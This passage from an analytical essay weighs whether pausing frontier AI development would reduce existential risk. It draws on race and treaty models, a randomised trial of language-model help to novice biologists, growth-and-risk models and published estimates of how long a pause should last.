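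A constant 10% a year looks crude given these estimates, because outsiders would have almost no chance of overtaking the leader in the first months of a pause and a higher chance later. If the leading companies stop well short of superintelligence, a follower that catches up with them would still be far from building it, and would have no one left to copy.

Open-weight models help developers outside a pause catch up with the leaders. Anyone can download the trained parameters once they are published, and a pause can't undo those downloads. These models trail the best closed ones. If the lag were six months when the leaders stopped, any group with enough chips could start from six months behind, however weak its own research had been. The lag therefore affects both how many unpaused actors are within reach of the frontier and how close they are to it.

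Openness can also slow a race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers an ideal case in which every laboratory publishes its findings immediately, so none can get ahead and none gains by hurrying. Gan notes that actual releases arrive late and leave out some research. They also reach foreign rivals, so a country that pauses while its companies keep publishing would help the developers it most needs to slow down.

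### Whether followers would slow down

Supporters of a pause reply that followers slow down when leaders stop. The technical argument for this is strong, because a follower that relies on copying leaders loses its main source of progress. It is less clear that followers would choose to slow down.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms whose AI becomes dangerous when its capability runs too far ahead of safety. In one pattern of behaviour they study, the firm behind always races. The firm ahead races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. When the two are level, both pause, unless they are already too far beyond the safe level. The follower therefore keeps racing while the leader pauses, at least until it catches up.

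*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly treats the choice two states face between racing and pausing. Each state has one threshold of danger above which it would pause if its rival also paused, and a higher one above which it would pause even if its rival raced. Between the thresholds, both prefer a shared pause to a shared race, but each fears that the other will exploit its restraint. A government that came to see superintelligence as extremely dangerous would therefore pause without a treaty, but less alarmed governments would need some assurance that their rivals were pausing too, which verification is meant to provide.

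### One company, one country or a treaty

A company that is ahead of its competitors can pause alone, work on safety until one of them catches up, and then resume. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends on its own. But he thinks such leads last only a few months, and says it is unclear who is ahead.

If one laboratory slowed down, its competitors would probably slow down only part of the way. In Gan's model of competing laboratories, each one gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for all of them. When three laboratories race, the period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule limited all three to the share of computing power for capability research that was best for them as a group, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be 4.1%. One laboratory that adopted this share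 alone would achieve much less. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model.

A national pause removes the domestic part of the race. The AI Futures Project proposes four ways to enforce one or a slower pace:

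- Companies temporarily stop improving their leading models, for example by spending all computing power on customers.
- Companies must spend at least a set share of computing power on customers and another on published safety research, perhaps 70% and 25%.
- Companies may use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones trained at least nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government caps it, perhaps at 1% a month.

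The group likes the risk cap best in principle because it slows companies most when AI is most dangerous and could also help most with alignment. But Gan finds that when a foreign follower is racing, both the risk cap and the rule about older models lower the leader's own risk while raising the risk to the world. They slow the leader late in the period, so the follower can catch up when capabilities are already dangerously high. Minimum shares of computing power spread the delay more evenly. Which view is right depends partly on how fast the follower could advance without help, and the published figures provide little evidence on that.

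The AI Futures Project expects national measures to gain at most about a year unless China regulates too. It gives two reasons to expect that year to still be useful. First, China might follow the American example because it also wants AI to be safe, and if it came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again. Second, American companies are poorly protected against theft by other governments, so racing to powerful AI might let China steal it almost immediately, while slowing down and improving security first might lengthen the American lead.

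Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a slower pace in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, his case is that slower gains in capability could give researchers an extra year or two for alignment, testing and research into what happens inside models. He thinks current models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival AI companies, soon voiced support. If China needs about a year to catch up, the American lead could cover the first year of delay. A second year would require either China to slow down as well or the United States to get much better at stopping China from copying its work.

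A treaty could provide more time. Under Plan A, another AI Futures Project proposal, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race. They would pause AI development in 2035, when AI reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

Gan asks how long such an agreement could last if both countries joined voluntarily and each was tempted to cheat. Cooperation works when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a country that starts a secret project can reach the frozen frontier faster each year, and its rival has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months.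 If the cost of monitoring is halved, that extends to 31.8 months, and if it doubles, the agreement isn't worthwhile even at the start. These dates depend on assumed payoffs for each country, but response times would shrink under any treaty that lets computing power grow. Plan A's five-year pause would need cheaper monitoring, a faster response or verified safety commitments to last its full term.

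The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants a much stricter treaty. The plan is to first build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI worldwide, then use them for a coordinated halt. Bostrom describes Yudkowsky and Soares's version as a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Such a ban would slow or stop the growth in computing power that weakens the agreement in Gan's example. It would also require far more from governments and inspectors, since an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

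| Pause | Who could continue | Time it might buy |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Competitors at home and abroad | A few months, according to Bostrom |
| The United States | China, other states and users of open-weight models | About a year, according to the AI Futures Project |
| A verified agreement between the United States and China | Other states and secret projects | 19 to 32 months in Gan's example, years or decades according to the AI Futures Project |
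| The institute's treaty | Secret projects and states that refuse to join | No fixed end |

In the earlier worked example, these differences affect *u*. A one-company pause leaves *u* almost unchanged after the first few months, and a national pause lowers it for about a year. Only a treaty that most of the capable states joined could plausibly lower it from 10% a year to 1% for long.

### How a pause could backfire

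A pause can also raise *p* or *u* through its political effects. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen. If a government bans civilian AI but exempts national security, work may move into military programmes with less openness and more interest in destructive uses. An attempt to stop AI may convince other governments that AI is worth having. Parties to a treaty may cheat in secret, or accuse each other of cheating and end up in conflict.

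If governments pause too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If campaigners demand a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, people could also become less willing to support one later. Poorly designed rules may create paperwork for companies without reducing the real dangers. A campaign may also turn violent, polarise opinion or lead AI companies to unite against their critics and push safety researchers aside.

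A pause that works can have bad effects too. Bostrom worries that it might cause a recession, and that people who expect a poorer future might become more hostile to one another. Strict enforcement could require a system of control that outlives its purpose and pushes society towards totalitarianism. A short moratorium could also become a permanent ban, and humanity would never get the benefits of superintelligence. People who think humanity's potential depends on superintelligence would consider such a ban an existential catastrophe.

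Bostrom gives no probabilities for these dangers. Tighter enforcement would leave less room for secret projects but increase the risk of tyranny or a permanent ban. He accepts that calls for a pause could do good even if they failed, for example by bringing more money into safety research. He also allows for a modest agreement in which the United States and China, with neither ahead in AI, suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. That would avoid much of what he fears from a worldwide prohibition, but it would also gain less time.

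### Resuming with more computing power

If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, there will be four times as much after a one-year pause and about a thousand times as much after five years. Researchers may also find better algorithms during the pause. If companies put all of this into capability research as soon as the pause ends, they might advance far faster than if they had never stopped. Bostrom and the AI Futures Project worry about such a jump. Society would have had no chance to adapt to the intermediate systems, and safety researchers would have less time to test each one. In an extreme case, Bostrom writes, the pause might last until dangerous AI could run on consumer hardware, and nobody could then control who built it.

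Unused computing power is a bigger problem under treaties than under national pauses, because treaties can last longer and leave more of it idle. The AI Futures Project compares the idle chips to dry tinder, and in Plan A it proposes to address the problem through an arrangement it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Even a strict limit on training would not stop all progress. Engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might generate training data during the pause and store it for use afterward.

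In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan counters that extra computing power can be used to improve safety. Learn-then-replay uses it this way, and a longer pause frees even more of it. After five years, on the same assumptions, keeping the original pace would take less than a thousandth of the laboratory's computing power.

He also finds that a jump can lower risk even when safety research yields nothing. A laboratory that pauses for a year at the start and then resumes at full effort makes up most of the lost time, reaching the end of the period only about five months late. It also spends fewer months with dangerous systems in use. On balance, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. A year-long pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk instead, because the AI that the laboratory is holding is already too dangerous.

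This calculation assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. People who fear a jump think faster gains are more dangerous, because a developer in a hurry has less time to notice that a new model is behaving strangely. Gan acknowledges that catching up quickly could add risk if danger rises faster than speed does. His argument for a slow restart is therefore much stronger than his argument that a fast one would be harmless.

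A slow restart also needs enforcement. Gan assumes the laboratory follows the policy, but in his model of competing laboratories, each has a strong incentive to put its computing power into capability research. Unless a rule binds them all when the pause ends, the extra chips accumulated during it would probably be used for that research. A treaty that halts training but sets no terms for resuming it leaves that danger in place, and the danger grows with each year the chips accumulate.

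## Whether advanced AI would reduce the other risks

Waiting for superintelligence prolongs a danger only if superintelligence would have reduced it. Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could counter new bioweapons, help governments coordinate to avoid war, and advise them on the likely consequences of decisions that affect the whole world. He also expects the existential risk of a world without superintelligence to grow as other powerful technologies appear. People who favor developing superintelligence quickly often say it could also reduce natural threats such as asteroids. If they are right, each year of a pause leaves humanity exposed to dangers it could already have ended.

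In the rule for when to launch, *b*₁ is the hazard that remains after a successful transition, so it depends on how much advanced AI would reduce the other risks. Ord's estimates put the hazard from everything except AI at about 0.09% a year. A year's delay would add 0.08 percentage points of risk if superintelligence cut that hazard to 0.01%, but only 0.02 points if it cut it to 0.07%.

Alignment alone does not guarantee the larger cut in risk. A system that faithfully serves one government might make that government's rivals more afraid and more likely to attack. Some of the cut might also be possible without superintelligence, and a pause need not delay that part.

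### Protections that a pause could permit

Most defences against pandemics already exist in some form. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders against known dangerous sequences, and laboratories can look for new pathogens in waste water. Narrower AI could improve both, for example by recognising a dangerous order that a customer has split up or disguised. It could also help to design vaccines, though design is often not the slow part. Moderna settled the sequence of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later. A superintelligence might also shorten trials and manufacturing, but people would still have to build factories and persuade the public to accept the vaccine.

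Narrower tools could also reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. In the fault tree described earlier, software that halved the time needed to explain an alarm could cut the chance of missing the deadline from 37% to 14%. Image analysis could help inspectors count missile launchers, but better inspection alone would not produce a successor to New START. A superintelligence might find a bargain both sides would accept, or a way to verify warheads without revealing their design. Nobody knows whether leaders would take its advice in a crisis.

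Deflecting an asteroid doesn't require superintelligence. In 2022, NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, but nobody knows how to stop a supervolcanic eruption. Eliminating every natural risk would reduce the chance of extinction by only about one in a million per year. A ten-year delay would forgo a total reduction of about 1 in 100,000, so natural risks add almost nothing to the case for developing advanced AI quickly.

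| Risk | What narrower tools could do | What superintelligence might add |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Screen DNA orders, detect outbreaks, help design vaccines | Much faster development, defences against entirely new kinds of pathogen |
| Nuclear war | Explain false alarms sooner, monitor arsenals | New agreements, better advice in a crisis |
| Asteroids | Find and deflect them | Little |
| Supervolcanoes | Give earlier warning, support emergency food production | Possibly a way to prevent eruptions |
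| Unforeseen dangers | Little until someone identifies them | General problem-solving |

The last row matters most if Ord is right that more than half of the non-AI hazard comes from "other" and "unforeseen" dangers. A general problem-solver has its clearest advantage here, because nobody can build a specialised tool against an unidentified danger. But if superintelligence compressed decades of science into a few years, unforeseen dangers could arrive sooner, along with the defences.

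Whether people could use the narrower tools during a pause depends on its terms. A ban on training larger models would leave today's systems available, but other designs would not. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models a version of learn-then-replay that puts all spare computing power into safety research. Customers receive nothing for the first two years and lose 13% of the value of their services over five years. If safety research is as productive as the model's fitted rate implies, the version with the smallest loss spends 7.5 months on learning and gives up 4.1% of the five-year value. The customers include vaccine researchers, but the model counts their loss only as lost services, with no effect on the chance of a pandemic.

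### How AI could make the same risks worse

AI that helps a vaccine researcher grow cells and plan experiments could also help someone build a biological weapon. Attackers may benefit sooner than defenders, because an attacker needs only one working pathogen, while defenders have to produce a response and distribute it to billions of people.

Nuclear deterrence depends on each country's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made it possible to track submarines or mobile missile launchers, a country might fear losing its weapons in a first strike. It might then keep them on higher alert or give commanders more freedom to launch them. Either response would make an accidental war more likely, even if nobody used the tracking system for an attack. Governments might also use AI to speed up their decisions, which would leave less time to recognise a false alarm.

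The race to build superintelligence could start a war. A government that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance from superintelligence might attack the rival's data centres while it still could. A pause that both sides could verify would remove much of this motive. Nuclear risk could therefore be lower during such a pause than during the race, in which case estimates that assume no pause would overstate the danger of waiting.

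### Pausing at a dangerous level

Some people expect the other risks to rise before superintelligence and fall after it, because attackers may benefit from AI sooner than defenders. If so, the risk added by a pause depends on how advanced AI is when the pause begins. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the yearly hazard from sources other than AI takeover is 0.09% now, would rise to 0.3% for the three years before superintelligence, and would then drop to 0.01%. Compared with spending the same years in the safer world after superintelligence, a five-year pause would add about 0.4 percentage points of risk if it began today and about 1.45 points if it began at the peak.

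Someone who accepts these numbers could argue for passing through the dangerous years quickly, or for pausing before them to prepare. If five years of work on defences halved the peak annual hazard from 0.3% to 0.15%, that would reduce the total risk over the three dangerous years by 0.45 percentage points. This is slightly more than the 0.4 points the pause would add, before counting any improvement in alignment.

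The late pause that Bostrom prefers might fall near the peak, but weapon makers would gain nothing from the new system if only safety researchers could use it. The hazard from misuse depends on who can use an AI and what protections are in place, as well as on what the AI can do. Even if capability were frozen, the hazard could rise as people learned to get more out of existing models, or fall as governments introduced screening and companies improved their safeguards.

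### Evidence from a biology laboratory

The best direct evidence on whether AI already helps potential weapon makers is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks from June 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and their only training covered safety and, briefly, the use of language models.

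The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. The main outcome was completing three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

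| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | No significant difference (*P* = 0.76) |
| Cell culture, everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% | Just short of significance (*P* = 0.059) |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% | Significant (*P* = 0.025) |

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from the study's five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

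Over the eight weeks, participants who had access to the models came to see them as less useful, while those without access came to see them as more useful. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA.

Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the completion rate observed in the internet group, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

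The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into a complete project. Participants were novices, whereas trained biologists can recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why other studies have found that AI speeds up expert researchers. If so, the main danger could come from people who already have most of the skills, and a trial of novices would miss it. The models tested are also more than a year old. OpenAI released GPT-5 on day 28 of the trial, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since it ended.

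For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimated 0.3%, but 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but the institute reported that OpenAI's o3 already had. The median expert thought that mandatory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models would together reduce the risk from 1.5% to 0.4%.

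Participants in the trial had access to o3, but it did not measurably help them finish the core tasks. The jump to 1.5% may therefore be too large for models at that level, at least when novices use them. Hong and colleagues warn that written tests can overstate how much a model helps in a real laboratory, and they apply this warning to results that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026. But if the experts are roughly right, existing policies could remove more than 90% of the added risk with AI capability unchanged. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is far from extinction, so these percentages are not values for *b*.

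The evidence so far weakly supports the view that the world has begun to climb towards a peak. There is even less evidence on whether the same models help professionals develop vaccines or detect outbreaks, which the trial did not test. A pause that reduced either this kind of help or the kind the trial tested would probably reduce both.

### When faster progress lowers risk

A formula shows when Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for faster progress works and when it fails. In their first model, which includes only state risk, let *δ*(*A*) be the yearly hazard at technology level *A*, and let *v*(*A*) be the speed of progress at that level. The cumulative risk over the whole future is

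*X* = ∫ (*δ*(*A*) / *v*(*A*)) d*A*,

and the chance of surviving indefinitely is *e*^(−*X*). Doubling the speed through a dangerous range of technology halves that range's contribution to *X*.

If the hazard never falls quickly enough towards zero, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary speed-up. A permanent halt also makes catastrophe certain in the model, since some hazard always remains. The 2024 version of the paper illustrates this with a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

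In one of the paper's numerical examples, the hazard is 0.1% a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. With the same numbers, halting all technological progress for ten years would lower it by about 0.6 points, if nothing else changed during the halt.

In the model, the world becomes safer only in the distant future. In the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter on an earlier version pointed out that its graphs covered hundreds of years, while people worried about AI usually think in decades. Over the first hundred years of one graph, faster growth seemed to increase the risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is about whether a catastrophe ever happens, and they accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology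 down.

Their second model explains why the hazard might fall. The hazard is proportional to *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*, where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of potential consumption that society keeps after paying for safety. Better technology therefore raises the hazard, and more spending on safety lowers it. As people grow richer, an extra purchase matters less and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the hazard first rises and then falls quickly enough to leave a chance of lasting survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve economists use for problems that growth first worsens and later reduces, such as pollution.

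These results apply to technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that the first model assumes a "perfectly balanced acceleration" in everything that affects the hazard, and they give an example where unbalanced acceleration is disastrous. Suppose safety measures improve at a fixed pace regardless of technology, so that the hazard is *A* × (1 + *t*)^(−2). If *A* grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

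People who want an AI pause believe something like this second case. They think AI capability is advancing faster than alignment research and regulation, which take time and do not automatically speed up as capability does. The first model neither supports nor refutes this view, because it gives every part of technology the same acceleration.

### What transition risk changes

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well. If the transition hazard per year is proportional to *v*^*ζ*, where *v* is the speed, doubling the speed multiplies the hazard by 2^*ζ* but halves how long it lasts. The total therefore changes by a factor of 2^(*ζ* − 1). When *ζ* is 1, each new technology carries the same risk however quickly the next one follows, so speed has no effect on the total. Doubling the speed raises the total by 41% when *ζ* is 1.5 and lowers it by 29%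 when *ζ* is 0.5.

Good policy makes speed less dangerous in their model. Once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as

*ζ* < 1 + *β* / (*γ* − 1),

where *γ*, which must be greater than 1, measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. If *β* and *γ* are both 2, *ζ* can be anything below 3. But this depends on an assumption that one safety measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring waste water works that way, since the same samples can reveal a leak from any laboratory. Protective equipment does not, because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula gives the first kind of measure too much weight.

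In the latest version of the paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive "and may easily be high". In a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on the paper by the business newsletter 2PM, they add that this rate can be finite if fast experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

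In a simplified case, the state hazard is *s* a year and the transition hazard is *cv*² a year, where *v* is the speed of technological progress and *c* is a constant. Advancing technology by one unit takes 1/*v* years, so the total risk per unit is *s*/*v* + *cv*. This risk is lowest when *v* = √(*s*/*c*). If there is no state hazard, slower is always safer. If someone uses the natural extinction rate for *s* when the true hazard is a thousand times higher, they will choose a speed about 32 times too slow.

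2PM goes too far in concluding from the paper that pausing when danger already exists "merely increases exposure time". The paper compares growth rates for technology in general, but an AI pause would stop one technology for a limited period while others advanced. A world that paused AI for five years and then resumed would still have a positive long-run growth rate. The pause could lower total risk if people learned enough during it, a possibility the simplified case leaves out by holding *c* constant.

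The newsletter post *AI acceleration* also uses the paper to argue for faster AI, but it reports a more cautious result from the economist Charles Jones. In his model, people who care a lot about risk should not accept much danger from AI for the sake of economic growth, and even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction. They might accept more danger if AI could help people live longer. A critique of an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, *existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, found some common objections to the paper's model weak and others strong, and judged that readers should not change their views much because of it.

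### Whether the danger would really pass

Many people who consider existential risk high today expect it to fall sharply if humanity survives the next few centuries. They call the present a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that this expectation needs a separate argument and that the case for it is weak. The critic of the sail comparison described earlier had a similar doubt.

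Thorstad's models show how much depends on the fall. If the risk is 20% a century for ever, humanity can expect about four more centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth only a tenth of a century like ours. If the risk is 20% for *N* centuries and then falls to *r*ₗ, the same cut is worth

0.1 × [1 − 0.8^*N*] + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8^(*N* − 1) × (1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ

centuries. With *r*ₗ at 0.1%, that is about 20 centuries if the danger ends after this one. It is 2.8 if the danger lasts ten centuries and 0.4 if it lasts twenty. So a valuable long future requires both a short period of danger and a very low risk afterwards.

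People who expect superintelligence within decades have an answer to the first requirement, but the second is harder to meet. In *High risk, low reward*, a later paper on the subject, Thorstad calculates that if risk starts at 20% a century, cutting it by 90% in every future century would extend the expected future from four centuries to 49. That would be a very large improvement by ordinary standards, but far short of the millions of years that some arguments for reducing existential risk assume.

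Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer the Kuznets curve as the missing argument, because a richer society would choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad criticised the model in an earlier draft of their paper, and they believe the newer version withstands his criticism. The argument is plausible when a government can make its own country safer by spending more. It is weaker for dangers caused by rivalry, because a rich state may keep its nuclear weapons as long as another state does. The model also assumes good policy, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy falls far short.

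If greater wealth does reduce risk, some of that reduction would still happen during a pause. An economy that grew by 2% a year without more advanced AI would be about 22% larger after ten years. The pause would delay only the additional wealth from superintelligence. Opponents of a pause can reply that this wealth would be vast, and that superintelligence could also offer protections that no amount of ordinary spending would buy.

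Thorstad's objection weakens both the case for speed and the case for caution. If superintelligence would not reduce the other risks, they give no reason to hurry. But humanity's expected future would then be short even after a safe transition, so avoiding an AI catastrophe would save less future life. Advocates of a pause who appeal to millions of years of future life are assuming that the danger will pass, so they should take seriously the possibility that superintelligence would end it. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive can want them protected from AI, nuclear war and pandemics without assuming that the danger will pass or that superintelligence would end it.

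### Speeding up protection and slowing down danger

Differential technological development means bringing forward protective technologies and holding back dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. If the danger from pathogens were proportional to attackers' power divided by defenders' power, doubling only the defenders' power would halve the danger, while doubling both would leave it unchanged.

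An AI pause can be part of this approach if it stops the most dangerous training but lets alignment research and specialised tools continue. Deciding which tools count as protective is difficult. In Hong and colleagues' trial, AI seemed to help most with growing human cells, a skill useful for making both vaccines and pathogens. A model that designs proteins for medicines might also design toxins. Regulators would also have to decide when a narrow tool had become general enough to ban, and companies would have an incentive to describe their most capable systems as medical software.

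Some technologies are easier to classify. Cleaner indoor air and waste-water monitoring protect people without helping an attacker much. So does screening DNA orders, although it works well only if nearly all suppliers take part, because a customer refused by one company can try another. For nuclear weapons, the protective tools are those that give leaders more time and better information, such as software that explains a false alarm. Software that finds another country's submarines is not protective in this sense, even if the navy using it considers it defensive.

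These choices could substantially change how much risk a pause adds. Suppose a pause allowed enough protective work to halve Ord's rate for engineered pandemics, from 0.034% to 0.017% a year. If superintelligence would have ended that risk, a ten-year pause would then add about 0.17 percentage points of pandemic risk instead of 0.34. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because the defences would take several years to build and some would have arrived without a pause. There would be no reduction if a badly designed ban also stopped the protective work.

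## What published estimates imply for the length of a pause

Stephen McAleese's 2022 report, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, contains the fullest early calculation of how long to wait. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment work lowers that chance by one percentage point. Natural risks, nuclear war and environmental damage together add only about 0.003% a year. On these figures, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

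### McAleese's calculation

McAleese chose 50% as a figure between two others and calls it very uncertain. Ord estimates a 10% risk from AI this century, but he assumes that people will work hard to prevent a disaster, so the risk should be higher for a launch in 2022, before most of that work. With no alignment work at all, McAleese thinks the risk could be 90% or more.

The yearly fall of one percentage point is a guess too. Researchers will probably solve the easier problems first, so progress would slow. But more people are joining the field, and their experiments become more relevant as AI comes to resemble the systems that will eventually matter. McAleese assumes that these effects roughly cancel, so that the risk falls in a straight line and is close to zero after 50 years.

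The 0.003% figure excludes the largest non-AI risks in Ord's table, which are engineered pandemics and the "unforeseen" and "other" anthropogenic risks. McAleese treats these as transition risks from future technologies such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Together they total about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI.

If the risk is spread evenly, 8% a century is a little over 0.08% a year, or about 0.09% with the state risks included. One percentage point a year is still about eleven times as much. The table uses McAleese's guesses and his assumption that an aligned superintelligence would end all other existential risk.

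| Delay | AI risk at launch | Total risk, counting only state risks | Total risk, counting all non-AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 40% | 40% | 40.5% |
| 50 years | about 0 | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| 100 years | about 0 | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| 300 years | about 0 | 1% | 24% |
| 1,000 years | about 0 | 3% | 60% |

McAleese writes that if state risks were the only other danger, humanity could delay for 1,000 years without much risk building up. The third column supports this, although the last 950 years would bring no further benefit. When he includes the other technologies, he rejects delays of hundreds or thousands of years. A 300-year delay would still be safer than launching immediately, but much more dangerous than a 50-year delay.

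Spreading the 8% evenly probably overstates the risk people would face during a short pause. Many of these technologies do not exist yet, so the annual risk should start below 0.08% and later rise above it. McAleese considers building superintelligence first, so that people would have its help when the other technologies arrive. But hurrying would leave less time for alignment, which could cancel the benefit. He would rather slow all the dangerous technologies together.

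### How much depends on the one-point guess

Nobody has measured how much a year of alignment work lowers the risk. McAleese describes two ways to estimate it, one starting from a year's progress and the other from the time needed to solve the whole problem. But he gets the second figure, 50 years, by multiplying out the first, so it isn't an independent check.

He argues that a guess within a factor of ten is good enough, because existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude. That holds for the state risks, where his margin is a factor of 300, but only barely for the full 0.09%. Under the rule for when to launch, with a starting AI risk of 50%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.046 percentage points, about a twentieth of his guess. With a starting risk of 10%, the reduction must exceed 0.082 points, about a twelfth of his guess.

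A reader of the report doubted that risk would fall in a straight line, since going from 2% to 1% is likely to take much longer than going from 50% to 49%. McAleese replied that he had expected more researchers and more relevant research to make up for diminishing returns, but may have underestimated how much returns diminish. The report also says that average progress is linear even if actual progress is not. That is true of any curve, and it doesn't help with a decision about next year, which depends on what that year's work will achieve.

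The next table replaces the straight line with a curve on which safety work removes the same share of the remaining risk each year. The risk from other hazards stays at 0.09% a year.

| Fall in AI risk at the start, per year | Best delay from 50% | Total risk | Best delay from 10% | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 24 years | 2.6% | 5 years | 0.5% |
| 1 point | 122 years | 14% | 24 years | 3% |
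| 0.1 points | 234 years | 44% | 18 years | 9.8% |
| 0.05 points | 47 years | 49.9% | none | 10% |

In the second row, diminishing returns lengthen the best delay from 50 years to 122 because the problem takes longer to solve, although McAleese expected them to rule out very long delays. Even with the longer delay, total risk is 14% instead of 4.5%. In the third row, a pause of 234 years lowers total risk by less than six percentage points. No one could trust a yearly hazard of 0.09% over such a period, or expect a treaty to last that long, so this row gives little practical support for a long pause.

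Other published guesses about safety progress are far more optimistic than McAleese's. At the rate Gan fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments, the remaining hazard falls by nearly two-thirds in a year, compared with about 3% in the first year of McAleese's estimate.

Progress could also speed up during a long pause. McAleese thinks genetic engineering might produce much more intelligent people within several decades. He expects them to advance both AI and alignment, but alignment more, because trial and error might be enough to build a superintelligence, while aligning one may take foresight and mathematical ability. Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares similarly suggest having a team of genetically engineered geniuses guide the transition. A reader pointed out that such people might not share everyone else's values and might dominate people without the enhancement, and McAleese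 agreed that he had said too little about these dangers.

### Four other positions

One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion proposed a test for a ten-year delay. With non-AI risk at 0.1% a year and a 10% risk from superintelligence built now, the delay is worthwhile if it would bring AI risk below 9% (more exactly, 9.1%). Both inputs are assumed, though 0.1% is close to the sum of Ord's non-AI figures. The test covers only one length of delay. If AI risk fell to 9.2% in two years and then stopped falling, a two-year pause would be worthwhile but a ten-year pause would not.

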